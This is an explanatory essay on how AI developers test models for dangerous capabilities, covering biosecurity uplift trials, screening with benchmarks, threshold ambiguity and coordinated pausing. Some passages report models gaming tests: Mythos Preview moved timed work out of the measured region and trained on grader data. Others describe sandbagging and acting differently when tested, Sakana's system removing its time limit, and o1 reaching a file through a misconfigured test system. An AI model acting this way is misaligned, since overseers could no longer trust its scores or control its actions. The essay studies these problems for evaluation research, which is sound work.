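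In another test, Anthropic and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics had models predict how well genetic sequences would work and design better ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for this work, asking them to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of the human scores but below the best person's. These human scores make the result much easier to interpret, but Dyno needed years of recruiting to collect them. The test measures a skill that many projects need, most of them harmless, so a pass is only an early sign of danger.

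OpenAI has moved toward simulations of laboratory work. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that an outside firm tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using three harmless organisms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI built them because existing benchmarks use images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday work.

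A model that fails a good simulation probably can't run the real project alone, though it might still help a person who can. A model that passes has shown it can do the thinking the project requires. But a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of, and it doesn't show whether someone with no training could follow the model's instructions at a real workbench.

### Comparing people with and without the model

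Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by randomly assigning some to use it and others to work without it. The difference between the two groups' results is called uplift. Unlike a score on a written test, uplift excludes what people could have found out without the model.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial of this kind. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts graded each answer out of 10 without knowing which group it came from.

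GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The experts may have gained more partly because OpenAI gave them a version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

The median participant took about three hours, so the trial used roughly 300 hours of participants' time, plus the grading. With 100 people, it could detect only very large effects. Participants also worked alone under a time limit, and GPT-4 couldn't browse the web or run code, whereas real attackers could work in groups for months. OpenAI suggested that such a trial could serve as a tripwire for more caution and further testing, but admitted that nobody knew how large a gain would be meaningful.

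In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed seven leading developers, of which only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. Anthropic's trial had groups of eight to ten people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan.

By 2026 the effects on written work were larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports a study in which novices worked on eight sets of problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also tried four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

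To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. No one wrote a protocol that would have worked. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than those with only the internet. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable.

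These three groups had 28 people in total, each with 16 hours, so the trial could take up to 448 hours of specialists' time. It was still too small to distinguish between similar models. In an earlier round, biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, one fewer than those using Opus 4.6. But each of these two groups had only ten people, and the earlier one had an extra day to use its 16 hours, so Opus 4.6 may not actually give worse advice.

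Measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. If a regulator instead compared each model with the one before it, five successive gains of 30% would each look modest, though together they would multiply people's performance by 3.7.

Comparing two models can still help track the pace of change. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This result is relevant to Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research, but it comes from a pilot on one task, and speeding up one program is a small part of a researcher's job.

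### Novices in a real laboratory

The closest thing so far to a limit eval for biological weapons is a trial by the research group Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience tried five tasks that together modeled the work of producing a virus, using a harmless one. They had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and were not taught how to do the tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers.

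Before the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% (4 of 77) and 6.6% (5 of 76). Models at the time already outscored experts on written biology tests, but they did not clearly improve novices' performance on these tasks.

With only nine successes in all, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If someone initially gave a 50% chance that AI doubled the odds and a 50% chance that it had no effect, learning only that the trial found no significant difference should lower the first estimate to about 40%.

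Other parts of the data suggest AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

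Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group lost confidence in the models between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practicing and can't easily get from text.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the research institute RAND. They looked at one task that began with choosing materials and a method on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that clumsy lab work was the main obstacle. But when the researchers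 read the participants' notebooks, they found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind those bad choices, and expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely for this task, although people who chose wrongly might have failed later for other reasons. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more broadly that biosecurity experts risk relying too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial partly supports this, since five people finished the core tasks with only the internet. But the organizers had given everyone a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so no participant had to organize a whole project.

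Written scores can therefore mislead in either direction. In mid-2025, a regulator who relied on virology exams would probably have overestimated how much a model could help a novice in the laboratory. A regulator who still relied on the laboratory trial at the end of 2026 might underestimate it. How well benchmark scores track real laboratory capabilities is an open question, and the Hewlett Foundation has given a University of Virginia team $3.4 million to study it, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

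### When models pass the tests that used to rule out danger

For several years, developers used inexpensive tests mainly to show that their models weren't dangerous. This reasoning was sound as long as the models failed the tests. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer use the result as evidence of safety, but still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

Anthropic reached this point for simple biological weapons with Opus 4 in 2025, when it could not rule out from its tests that the model would give serious help. By April 2026 the problem had spread, and the system card for Mythos Preview reports that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Anthropic dropped the biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. It also stopped counting a set of programming and research tasks as evidence that its models were far from automating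 AI research, because recent models had passed all but one of the thresholds. It kept those tasks only for comparing models.

The remaining evidence was mostly expert judgment. More than a dozen specialists tried to get Mythos Preview to help with catastrophic weapons, and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for the rare insight of a world-leading expert. Anthropic had decided beforehand that 4s from a third of the specialists would be a serious sign that the model could help create new weapons worse than any past pandemic.

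Anthropic asked 18 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level AI researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. The official who oversees the company's safety policy then judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. That may well have been right, but outsiders can't check this judgment as they could an exam score, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

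The threshold's wording had become a problem as well. Anthropic's policy referred to models that could "significantly help" skilled groups create new weapons. The company acknowledged that, read very literally, this already covered many models, simply because they make people more productive. It meant something much stronger and planned to revise the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold, and a month later Anthropic described the threshold as the point where a model functionally replaces rare expert talent. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that vague tripwires cause little trouble while models fail easy tests but leave a lot of room for interpretation when the results are close.

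In June 2026, Anthropic again concluded that its newest model, Mythos 5, was below the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty".

### What direct tests can miss, and the replies

A direct test measures what testers managed to get a model to do, which may be less than it can do. One of Anthropic's research tasks asks a model to make a program run as fast as possible, and a 300-fold speedup corresponds to about 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 fell short of that threshold with the standard software around it, reaching 190-fold, but passed it with an experimental version, reaching 427-fold. Anthropic also found that a bug had limited how much text some models could work with during its tests.

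Developers can reduce this problem by trying hard to get high scores from their models. Anthropic refines its prompts after failures, gives models search and research tools, tests versions without safeguards and reports the best result. Even so, outside reviewers of the genetic-sequence test estimated that people had received two to ten times the resources allowed to a later model, Mythos 5.1. Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting when a model comes close to the threshold.

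Scores can also be too high. In one task, Mythos Preview moved the real work outside the part of the program that the test was timing. In another, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic caught both by checking records of the runs, and left those runs out of the final scores. Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its assessment.

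A more basic objection is that nobody can write a direct test for a danger they haven't thought of. Karnofsky's list covers weapons, hacking, persuasion and autonomy, but leaves out most abilities that no person has. He acknowledges the gap and proposes a systematic effort to map every plausible threat. He also argues that his tripwire for AI research could give some warning of other dangers, because a model that can plan and troubleshoot long research projects could probably do the same in other fields.

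OpenAI has tried to test for this kind of ability more directly. The system card that Turner quotes describes an experimental test in which models invent new methods for problems in computational biology, and graders score how original the methods are and how well they work. The concern is that scientific creativity might lead to threats "that are hard to anticipate". Such a test can show that a model is inventive without showing what someone might invent with it.

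Time is the hardest constraint on the strongest tests. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions. Together they spent more than 22,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work. The trial began in June 2025, and the paper came out the following February. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial. If models' time horizons double every three and a half months, they grow more than fourfold between the start of such a trial and its publication.

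Supporters of direct tests don't propose running a trial like that before every release. Cheaper tests can show which models need one, and general scores can help decide when to start. Developers can also start trials before the final version of a model is ready. Anthropic ran its human trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier version, then used automated tests to check that the final version had similar abilities. A company that can't finish a test in time can put the safeguards in place anyway, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

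Karnofsky suggests another way to save time: measuring the danger before the model exists. Researchers could have a human expert advise novices by text message, as a future AI might, and see how much more the novices achieve. If the expert couldn't help them much remotely, a model as good as the expert probably couldn't either. If the expert helped a lot, developers would know what level of advice to watch for in new models. Such a trial would take as long as any other, but its results wouldn't go out of date with each new model.

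### General scores and direct tests compared

The table compares general scores, such as MMLU results, with direct tests ranging from written questions to laboratory trials. The lead times come from 2023 to 2026 and may not hold in the future.

| | General test scores | Direct evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Often one to several years before developers reported that they couldn't rule out a danger | About one to three months in 2025 and 2026, and possibly none if a trial takes longer than the model's release |
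| Specificity | Low: a high score doesn't show which danger is near, or whether any is | High for the ability tested, though written questions can overstate practical help |
| Cost | Low: mostly computing time, once the test and human baseline exist | Low for written questions, about 300 hours of participants' time for OpenAI's 2024 trial and more than 22,000 for the laboratory trial |
| Ease of gaming | Easy to raise by training on the questions or lower with a poor prompt, but outsiders can often repeat the test | A developer can get a low result by making little effort, and outsiders can rarely repeat a trial or check expert judgments |
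| Unforeseen dangers | Some coverage, because many abilities tend to rise together, but no indication of what the danger is | Little or none, except through broad tests of research skill and creativity |

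## General test scores as a first screen

Some companies use cheap general tests to decide when to run slower direct evaluations. A high general score triggers the direct evaluations, and only their results can delay a release or require new safeguards. Doctors use mammograms in a similar way, following up a suspicious image with a biopsy before they consider surgery.

A first screen can flag many harmless models as long as it rarely misses a dangerous one, whereas a threshold that triggers a halt has to separate dangerous models from safe ones fairly well.

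### How companies screen their models

Magic, a startup that builds AI for programmers, adopted one of the simplest screens in 2024. It would have to test its models for dangerous capabilities once they scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, gives a score of 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in the summer of 2024. Magic's threshold therefore seems to mark the point where it would catch up with its larger rivals, rather than the point where programming skill becomes dangerous. This makes some sense, because a model weaker than those already on sale gives an attacker little that is new. But the rivals' models may have safeguards that the weaker model lacks.

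METR wrote its template for companies in Magic's position. A company can skip the expensive evaluations as long as its models meet three conditions:

- They score below a set line on every general test, such as MMLU.
- They score below a set line on every low-cost test related to a specific danger.
- They have no special training on chemical or biological data.

A model that fails any one condition needs the full evaluations. METR leaves the thresholds blank for each company to fill in, but supplies scores for comparison. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. The company should set its threshold well below all of these. It should also estimate how much training computation its models would need to cross each threshold, so it knows when to start preparing the full evaluations.

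Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft tests its most advanced models for "leading indicators" of danger, using benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment, which rates its risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards before release. The framework doesn't specify what score counts as a frontier capability.

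Microsoft runs the screen during pretraining, after each main stage of training, before release, and at least every six months after that. The early runs allow the company to pause and add safeguards before training is complete. However, the screen covers only models that fall under laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, or that Microsoft has fine-tuned very heavily. Because those laws rely mainly on computation thresholds, Microsoft might never run the benchmark tests on a small, efficient model.

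### When to test again

Companies also need to decide when a model has improved enough to need new direct evaluations. In October 2024, Anthropic chose to run them after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after training. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computation, so three times the computation used three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months and a sixfold increase almost ten.

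Anthropic's earlier interval was three months. The company lengthened it after finding that frequent deadlines left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer contains a numerical trigger. The company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed. The policy doesn't define "significantly", so careful readers could disagree about whether a model qualifies.

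In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Among other problems, they found that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. Magic's 50% threshold is crude, but anyone with access to the model could check whether the model had crossed it.

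Anthropic has also turned one of its thresholds into a screen. Its first policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that reached a certain level of ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. In 2024, the company decided that this level didn't justify the safeguards and replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which prompts further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. A company can keep a threshold that proves too low as an early warning by making the consequence milder, although critics may see this as a weakened promise.

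### What a screen saves

Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a general test flags 98% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the safe ones. On average it sends 4.9 dangerous and 38 safe models to direct evaluation. If direct evaluation catches 90% of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, the two plans compare as follows:

| | Screen first | Directly evaluate all 100 |
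|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluations needed | 42.9 | 100 |
| Dangerous models caught | 4.41 | 4.5 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 1.9 | 4.75 |

The screen removes 57% of the testing but misses about one additional dangerous model for every 1,100 models tested. A positive result from direct evaluation also becomes more informative, because the screen has already excluded most of the safe models. About 70% of the models flagged at both stages are dangerous, compared with 49% of those flagged when every model goes straight to direct evaluation.

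The saving matters most when skilled testers are scarce. If an agency could run only 43 direct evaluations and chose the models at random, it would catch about 1.9 of the five dangerous ones on average. With the screen, it would catch 4.4 for the same amount of work.

The screen avoids 2.85 false alarms for every 0.09 extra misses, so it reduces total harm if a miss is less than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is fifty times as bad, the screen is still worthwhile as long as each direct evaluation costs more than about 3% as much as a false alarm. For someone who fears a catastrophe thousands of times worse than a false alarm, evaluating every model directly is probably worth the expense.

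### When the two stages make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the two stages err independently, so a dangerous model that the general test misses is no harder than any other for direct evaluation to catch. This assumption is probably false, but with these error rates it hardly affects the number of dangerous models caught. The two stages together catch 4.4 if direct evaluation would have caught every model that the screen missed, and 4.5 if it would have missed them all.

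Overlapping mistakes have a bigger effect on false alarms. A safe but very capable model is likely to get a high general score, and may also do well enough on a hacking or biology test to look dangerous. If all the safe models that direct evaluation wrongly flags are of this kind, the screen removes none of them, and false alarms stay at 4.75. The screen still saves 57 evaluations, but a positive result is no more trustworthy than it would be without the screen.

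Independence between the tests matters more when a company treats low scores on both as separate reasons for confidence. Suppose it runs both tests on every model and takes precautions if either score is high. If the tests miss 2% and 10% of dangerous models independently, only 0.2% will get past both. But if the second test also misses every dangerous model the first one misses, 2% will. METR's template combines tests in this way, because a model avoids further evaluation only if it scores low on both the general tests and the tests for specific dangers.

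The larger problem is that the 98% and 90% rates may not apply to the models that matter most. A weak prompt, a software bug or missing tools can hide a model's abilities on both a general exam and a hacking test. According to an October 2024 review on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

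Screening can make this problem worse, because developers may save their best efforts for the second stage. Microsoft's deeper assessment includes fine-tuning the model on the ability being tested and connecting it to whatever tools help most. Its framework doesn't describe a comparable effort for the screen. A model whose abilities appear only with those techniques may therefore never reach the testers who would apply them.

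A model could also score low on purpose. Stelling and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which an AI system conceals a dangerous ability, among the reasons that AI may need more cautious risk management than older industries. A model that could recognize tests and had the goal of avoiding restrictions would have a reason to do badly at both stages. One limitation Anthropic lists in its August 2026 risk assessment is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

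A screen can also exclude a specialized model that the direct test might have caught. CAISI's scores for seven models from 2025 include a mild example. A screen set at 86% on MMLU-Pro would have exempted gpt-oss from a hacking test, although it had the second-highest hacking score. The other six would have been tested, including DeepSeek R1, which had the lowest hacking score.

To see how much these cases matter, suppose one of the five dangerous models is unusual and the other four behave as before. In the first case, testers fail to draw out the unusual model's abilities, so the screen flags it half the time and direct evaluation catches it 40% of the time. In the second, the model is specialized and the screen flags it only 40% of the time, although direct evaluation would catch it as reliably as any other. In the third, nobody has a test for the danger it poses.

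| The fifth dangerous model | Caught with the screen | Caught by evaluating all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Like the others | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Abilities not drawn out | 3.73 | 4.00 |
| Specialized | 3.89 | 4.50 |
| Danger with no test | 3.53 | 3.60 |

Poor testing and unknown dangers mostly weaken both plans, so dropping the screen would not help much. With the specialized model, the screen itself causes the failure, and the number of dangerous models missed rises from 0.5 to 1.11.

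A company can reduce that loss by directly evaluating some models whatever their general scores. METR's condition about chemical and biological training data does this for one kind of specialized model, and a similar rule could cover models trained mainly on material about hacking. The company could also directly evaluate a random sample of the models that the screen cleared, which is the only way to find out whether the screen flags 98% of dangerous models. Sampling one in ten of the cleared models would add about six tests in the example.

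Poor testing needs other fixes. Different teams could run the two stages with their own software, so that one team's bug or weak prompt wouldn't affect both results. An outside group with no stake in the model's release could also run one of the stages.

Any such arrangement would miss some dangers because the second-stage tests for them aren't ready. Microsoft tracks five dangerous capabilities but has defined risk levels for only three. It is still working out how to assess the other two, which are undermining human control and manipulating people on a large scale. A high general score can show that a model needs testing for these capabilities, but Microsoft doesn't yet have a finished test for either.

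### When every leading model passes

A screen saves work only if it clears some models. If it flags 95% of the safe ones, a company might as well evaluate every model directly. Old thresholds no longer help the leading developers choose which new models to examine. Their models passed 86% on MMLU, for example, years ago.

The same threshold can still be useful for screening a more varied group of models than the few at the frontier, which are expected to have high general scores. Microsoft develops many models designed for speed and low cost, and a regulator might have to deal with thousands of fine-tuned models from small companies. Screening could make a long evaluation unnecessary for many of these.

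Microsoft tries to keep its screen useful by replacing benchmarks as they become too easy. It includes a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70%. MMLU would not qualify, while Humanity's Last Exam still did when Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5%. ARC-AGI-3 would have qualified from its release in March 2026 until November, when two models passed 70%.

Replacing benchmarks keeps the scores informative but makes it harder to say what the screen measures. A company that moves to a harder exam has to choose a new threshold. If only the newest models can reach it, an older model may stop being flagged even though it is as dangerous as before. The company could set the new threshold at about the same level of ability by running both exams on the same models.

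Low-cost tests for specific dangers could also replace general exams as the first screen. Microsoft plans to move its screen toward such tests as they improve. They should flag fewer harmless models than general exams, but they also become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview already beats the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a screen based on expert performance there would probably flag most later frontier models.

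It therefore makes more sense for leading developers to evaluate every major new model directly and use general scores to decide how much of the testing to repeat. Under METR's template, a company can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing the model's general abilities with those of a fully tested model. For example, the company could repeat its human trials whenever a new model is 0.25 units above the last fully tested one on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, the best models took about five and a half months to improve by that much.

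That comparison would still miss a model that had improved mainly at one dangerous skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was far better at hacking than Kimi K3, released three months earlier. A developer that compared only general scores could have reused K3's reassuring hacking results for K3.1 Pro. To avoid this, it would need to run at least an inexpensive hacking test on each new version.

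## Whether a crossed threshold makes anyone act

When GPT-4 scored above 86% on MMLU in March 2023, no rule required anyone to respond. The score was evidence that models were becoming much more capable, but whether people act depends on more than the strength of the evidence.

### The fire alarm argument

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that fire alarms work by making it socially acceptable to leave. Most alarms ring when there is no fire, so smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of one. Yet people who would hesitate over the smoke will leave when they hear the alarm, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

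He relied on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. If the three had behaved as they would have alone, at least one of them would have responded in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), instead of three in eight. Each student was trying to look calm while checking how the others reacted.

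Yudkowsky thinks many people who say they are too uncertain to act on AI risk are held back by how other people are reacting. To check, he suggests they imagine that they still give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, but that everyone else agrees and thinks it right to act. If acting would feel much easier in that case, their hesitation was about other people rather than the date.

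Yudkowsky concluded that no milestone short of human-level AI would work as an alarm, because people could always argue about what it meant. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one predicted that no program would get 80% or 90% of Winograd schemas right. That prediction seems to have held, but only narrowly, since a system reached 90.1% in November 2019.

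One commenter compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the best estimate is that it will take 20 more, so someone who plans to start preparing when the estimate falls to five will never start. The comparison is too pessimistic about AI because some measures have risen steadily enough to support rough forecasts. But those forecasts were often wrong by a year or more, and the people who most need convincing can point to the errors.

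### Acting without an alarm

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) answered that people often respond to dangers without a fire alarm. There was no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole or nuclear weapons. A fire alarm has several effects, such as giving people an authority to point to when they leave, and other events can have some of the same effects. For example, a survey in which AI researchers give a 5% chance of extinction makes it a little easier for the next person to admit they are worried.

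Critics of this reply doubted that people coordinate well before a disaster unless something makes the danger common knowledge. They gave the response to COVID-19 as a counterexample. They also pointed out that alarms take money and effort, so nobody should expect one to appear by itself.

Grace's other suggestion partly answers this objection. A fire alarm works largely because people install it and practice responding to it, as when schools drill children to walk out when the bell rings, so people could build one for AI too. A test score could work the same way if governments and companies had agreed on a response and practiced it, even if the exact score was somewhat arbitrary.

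Without such an agreement, a person who sounds the alarm may have no specific action to ask for. In April 2022, after a run of striking AI results, the forum post *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, to declare an emergency. Its author soon retracted it as rash and lacking clear goals. The author still believed the post's estimate of when roughly human-level AI would arrive, but no longer expected an alarm to produce a well-coordinated response.

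A group can also make its members' worries visible to each other. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI could soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. An employee who had kept quiet because colleagues seemed calm could now read the names of those who were worried. The employees signed without waiting for a model to reach any particular score.

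### When people change their minds about a milestone

People may dismiss even an agreed milestone once a machine reaches it. Scott Alexander's 2024 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* describes this happening with chess, Winograd schemas and conversation. People had said that each would show real intelligence, then decided that it didn't once a machine had managed it.

He sees the same pattern in behavior that people once considered a sign of danger. The Japanese company Sakana made an AI system for writing research papers, and the system removed the time limit its developers had set. A programmer who looked into it found that the software sends each error to a language model to fix, so the model had removed the limit to fix a timeout error. In a hacking test, OpenAI's o1 had to read a protected file that the testers had accidentally made unreachable. It got the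 file through a badly configured part of the testers' system. OpenAI called this benign, but also an example of a model gathering resources to reach its goal in an unexpected way.

Alexander offers three explanations for why such events stop seeming important. Imitating intelligence may be easier than people thought, people may be too proud to credit a machine with it, or all intelligence may look like mere search and statistics once we see how it works. He accepts all three. He worries that nothing will seem scary after a real AI has done it, which makes it hard to draw a red line.

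Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect that some reinterpretation of a crossed threshold will be honest. The first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a program could play chess well without methods that would work elsewhere. He thought AlphaGo's victories at Go were different because its methods were more general.

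Arithmetic helps to separate learning from evasion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has general understanding. They expect it to pass a certain test 90% of the time if it has that understanding, and 30% of the time, by some shortcut, if it doesn't. A pass should then raise their estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%, and a failure should lower it to about 1.6%.

The person's estimates after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is, have to average out to the original 10%. The person expects a pass 36% of the time, and 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 1.6% is about 10%. It is therefore inconsistent to treat a failure as reassuring and a pass as meaningless. Etzioni took comfort in Alexa's failure on his trophy question, so he should have been at least slightly more worried when a machine could answer it.

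If researchers look into the pass and find that shortcuts work 60% of the time, not 30%, the estimate falls from 25% to about 14%. This revision counts as learning because it rests on new evidence about the test, like the experiment with nonsense Winograd sentences. But the estimate is still above 10%. Finding shortcuts can cancel the whole increase only if systems without understanding pass as often as systems with it.

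Small increases also add up. Five passes like that one, on otherwise independent tests, would raise the estimate from 10% to about 46%. Someone who dismissed each result as a trick would still be at 10%. Alexander makes a similar point without numbers, observing that a single advance looks like a trick, but ignoring many of them together looks like changing the standard after it has been met. Real tests overlap, so five passes should raise the estimate by less than this, but still above 10%.

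People can make a warning sign harder to explain away by writing down beforehand what it would mean. In *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, Wood (2023) asked people to name signs that AI was about to escape human control, so that they would have to rethink their views if those signs appeared. The answers included refusing commands, seeking power and behaving in ways nobody had planned. One person had once considered the Turing test a good sign but no longer did. A reader remarked that nearly everything on the list had already happened. The descriptions were so broad that a chatbot declining a request could count as refusing commands, so people could still dispute whether any sign had appeared. Wood also considered asking what signs should make people less worried, which would test optimists and pessimists equally.

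### Deciding on the response beforehand

An if-then commitment settles both what a result means and how to respond to it before anyone knows whose model will cross the threshold. Yudkowsky would probably still be skeptical. He argued that institutions competent enough to respond well to a warning would already have started preparing, and that people who put off preparing until later tend to put it off again when that time comes.

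The commitment is more convincing if doing nothing leads to a stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a small example. Automated monitors watch the company's models during training that involves tools, and page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of an important security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A similar rule in the smoke-filled room would have required the students to leave unless someone could show that there was no fire.

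OpenAI proposed something similar for whole training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026). Before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a developer should have to document the run's safety, ideally in a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. No alarm is needed under this rule, because the developer must justify continuing rather than wait for a reason to stop. OpenAI admits that such arguments can't yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation, so a company that wants to continue may accept a weak one.

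### Coordinated pausing

A developer that keeps its promise to stop may just fall behind its rivals. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which one developer's test result stops the others as well:

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
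4. Developers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Stopping the other developers too makes sense when they use similar methods and are only a few months behind, because their next models may well have the same ability. It also reduces the penalty for honest testing, because a developer that reports a failure no longer falls behind its rivals by doing so.

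The paper describes four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and pause if any of their models fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

If stopping is voluntary, no company can be sure that the others will stop. A company that thinks each of four rivals is 90% likely to stop, and that they decide independently, should put the chance of all four stopping at only 66%. An agreement would help, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law, which the paper treats as a major obstacle. A law requiring companies to stop would largely avoid that problem, but a legislature would have to pass it first.

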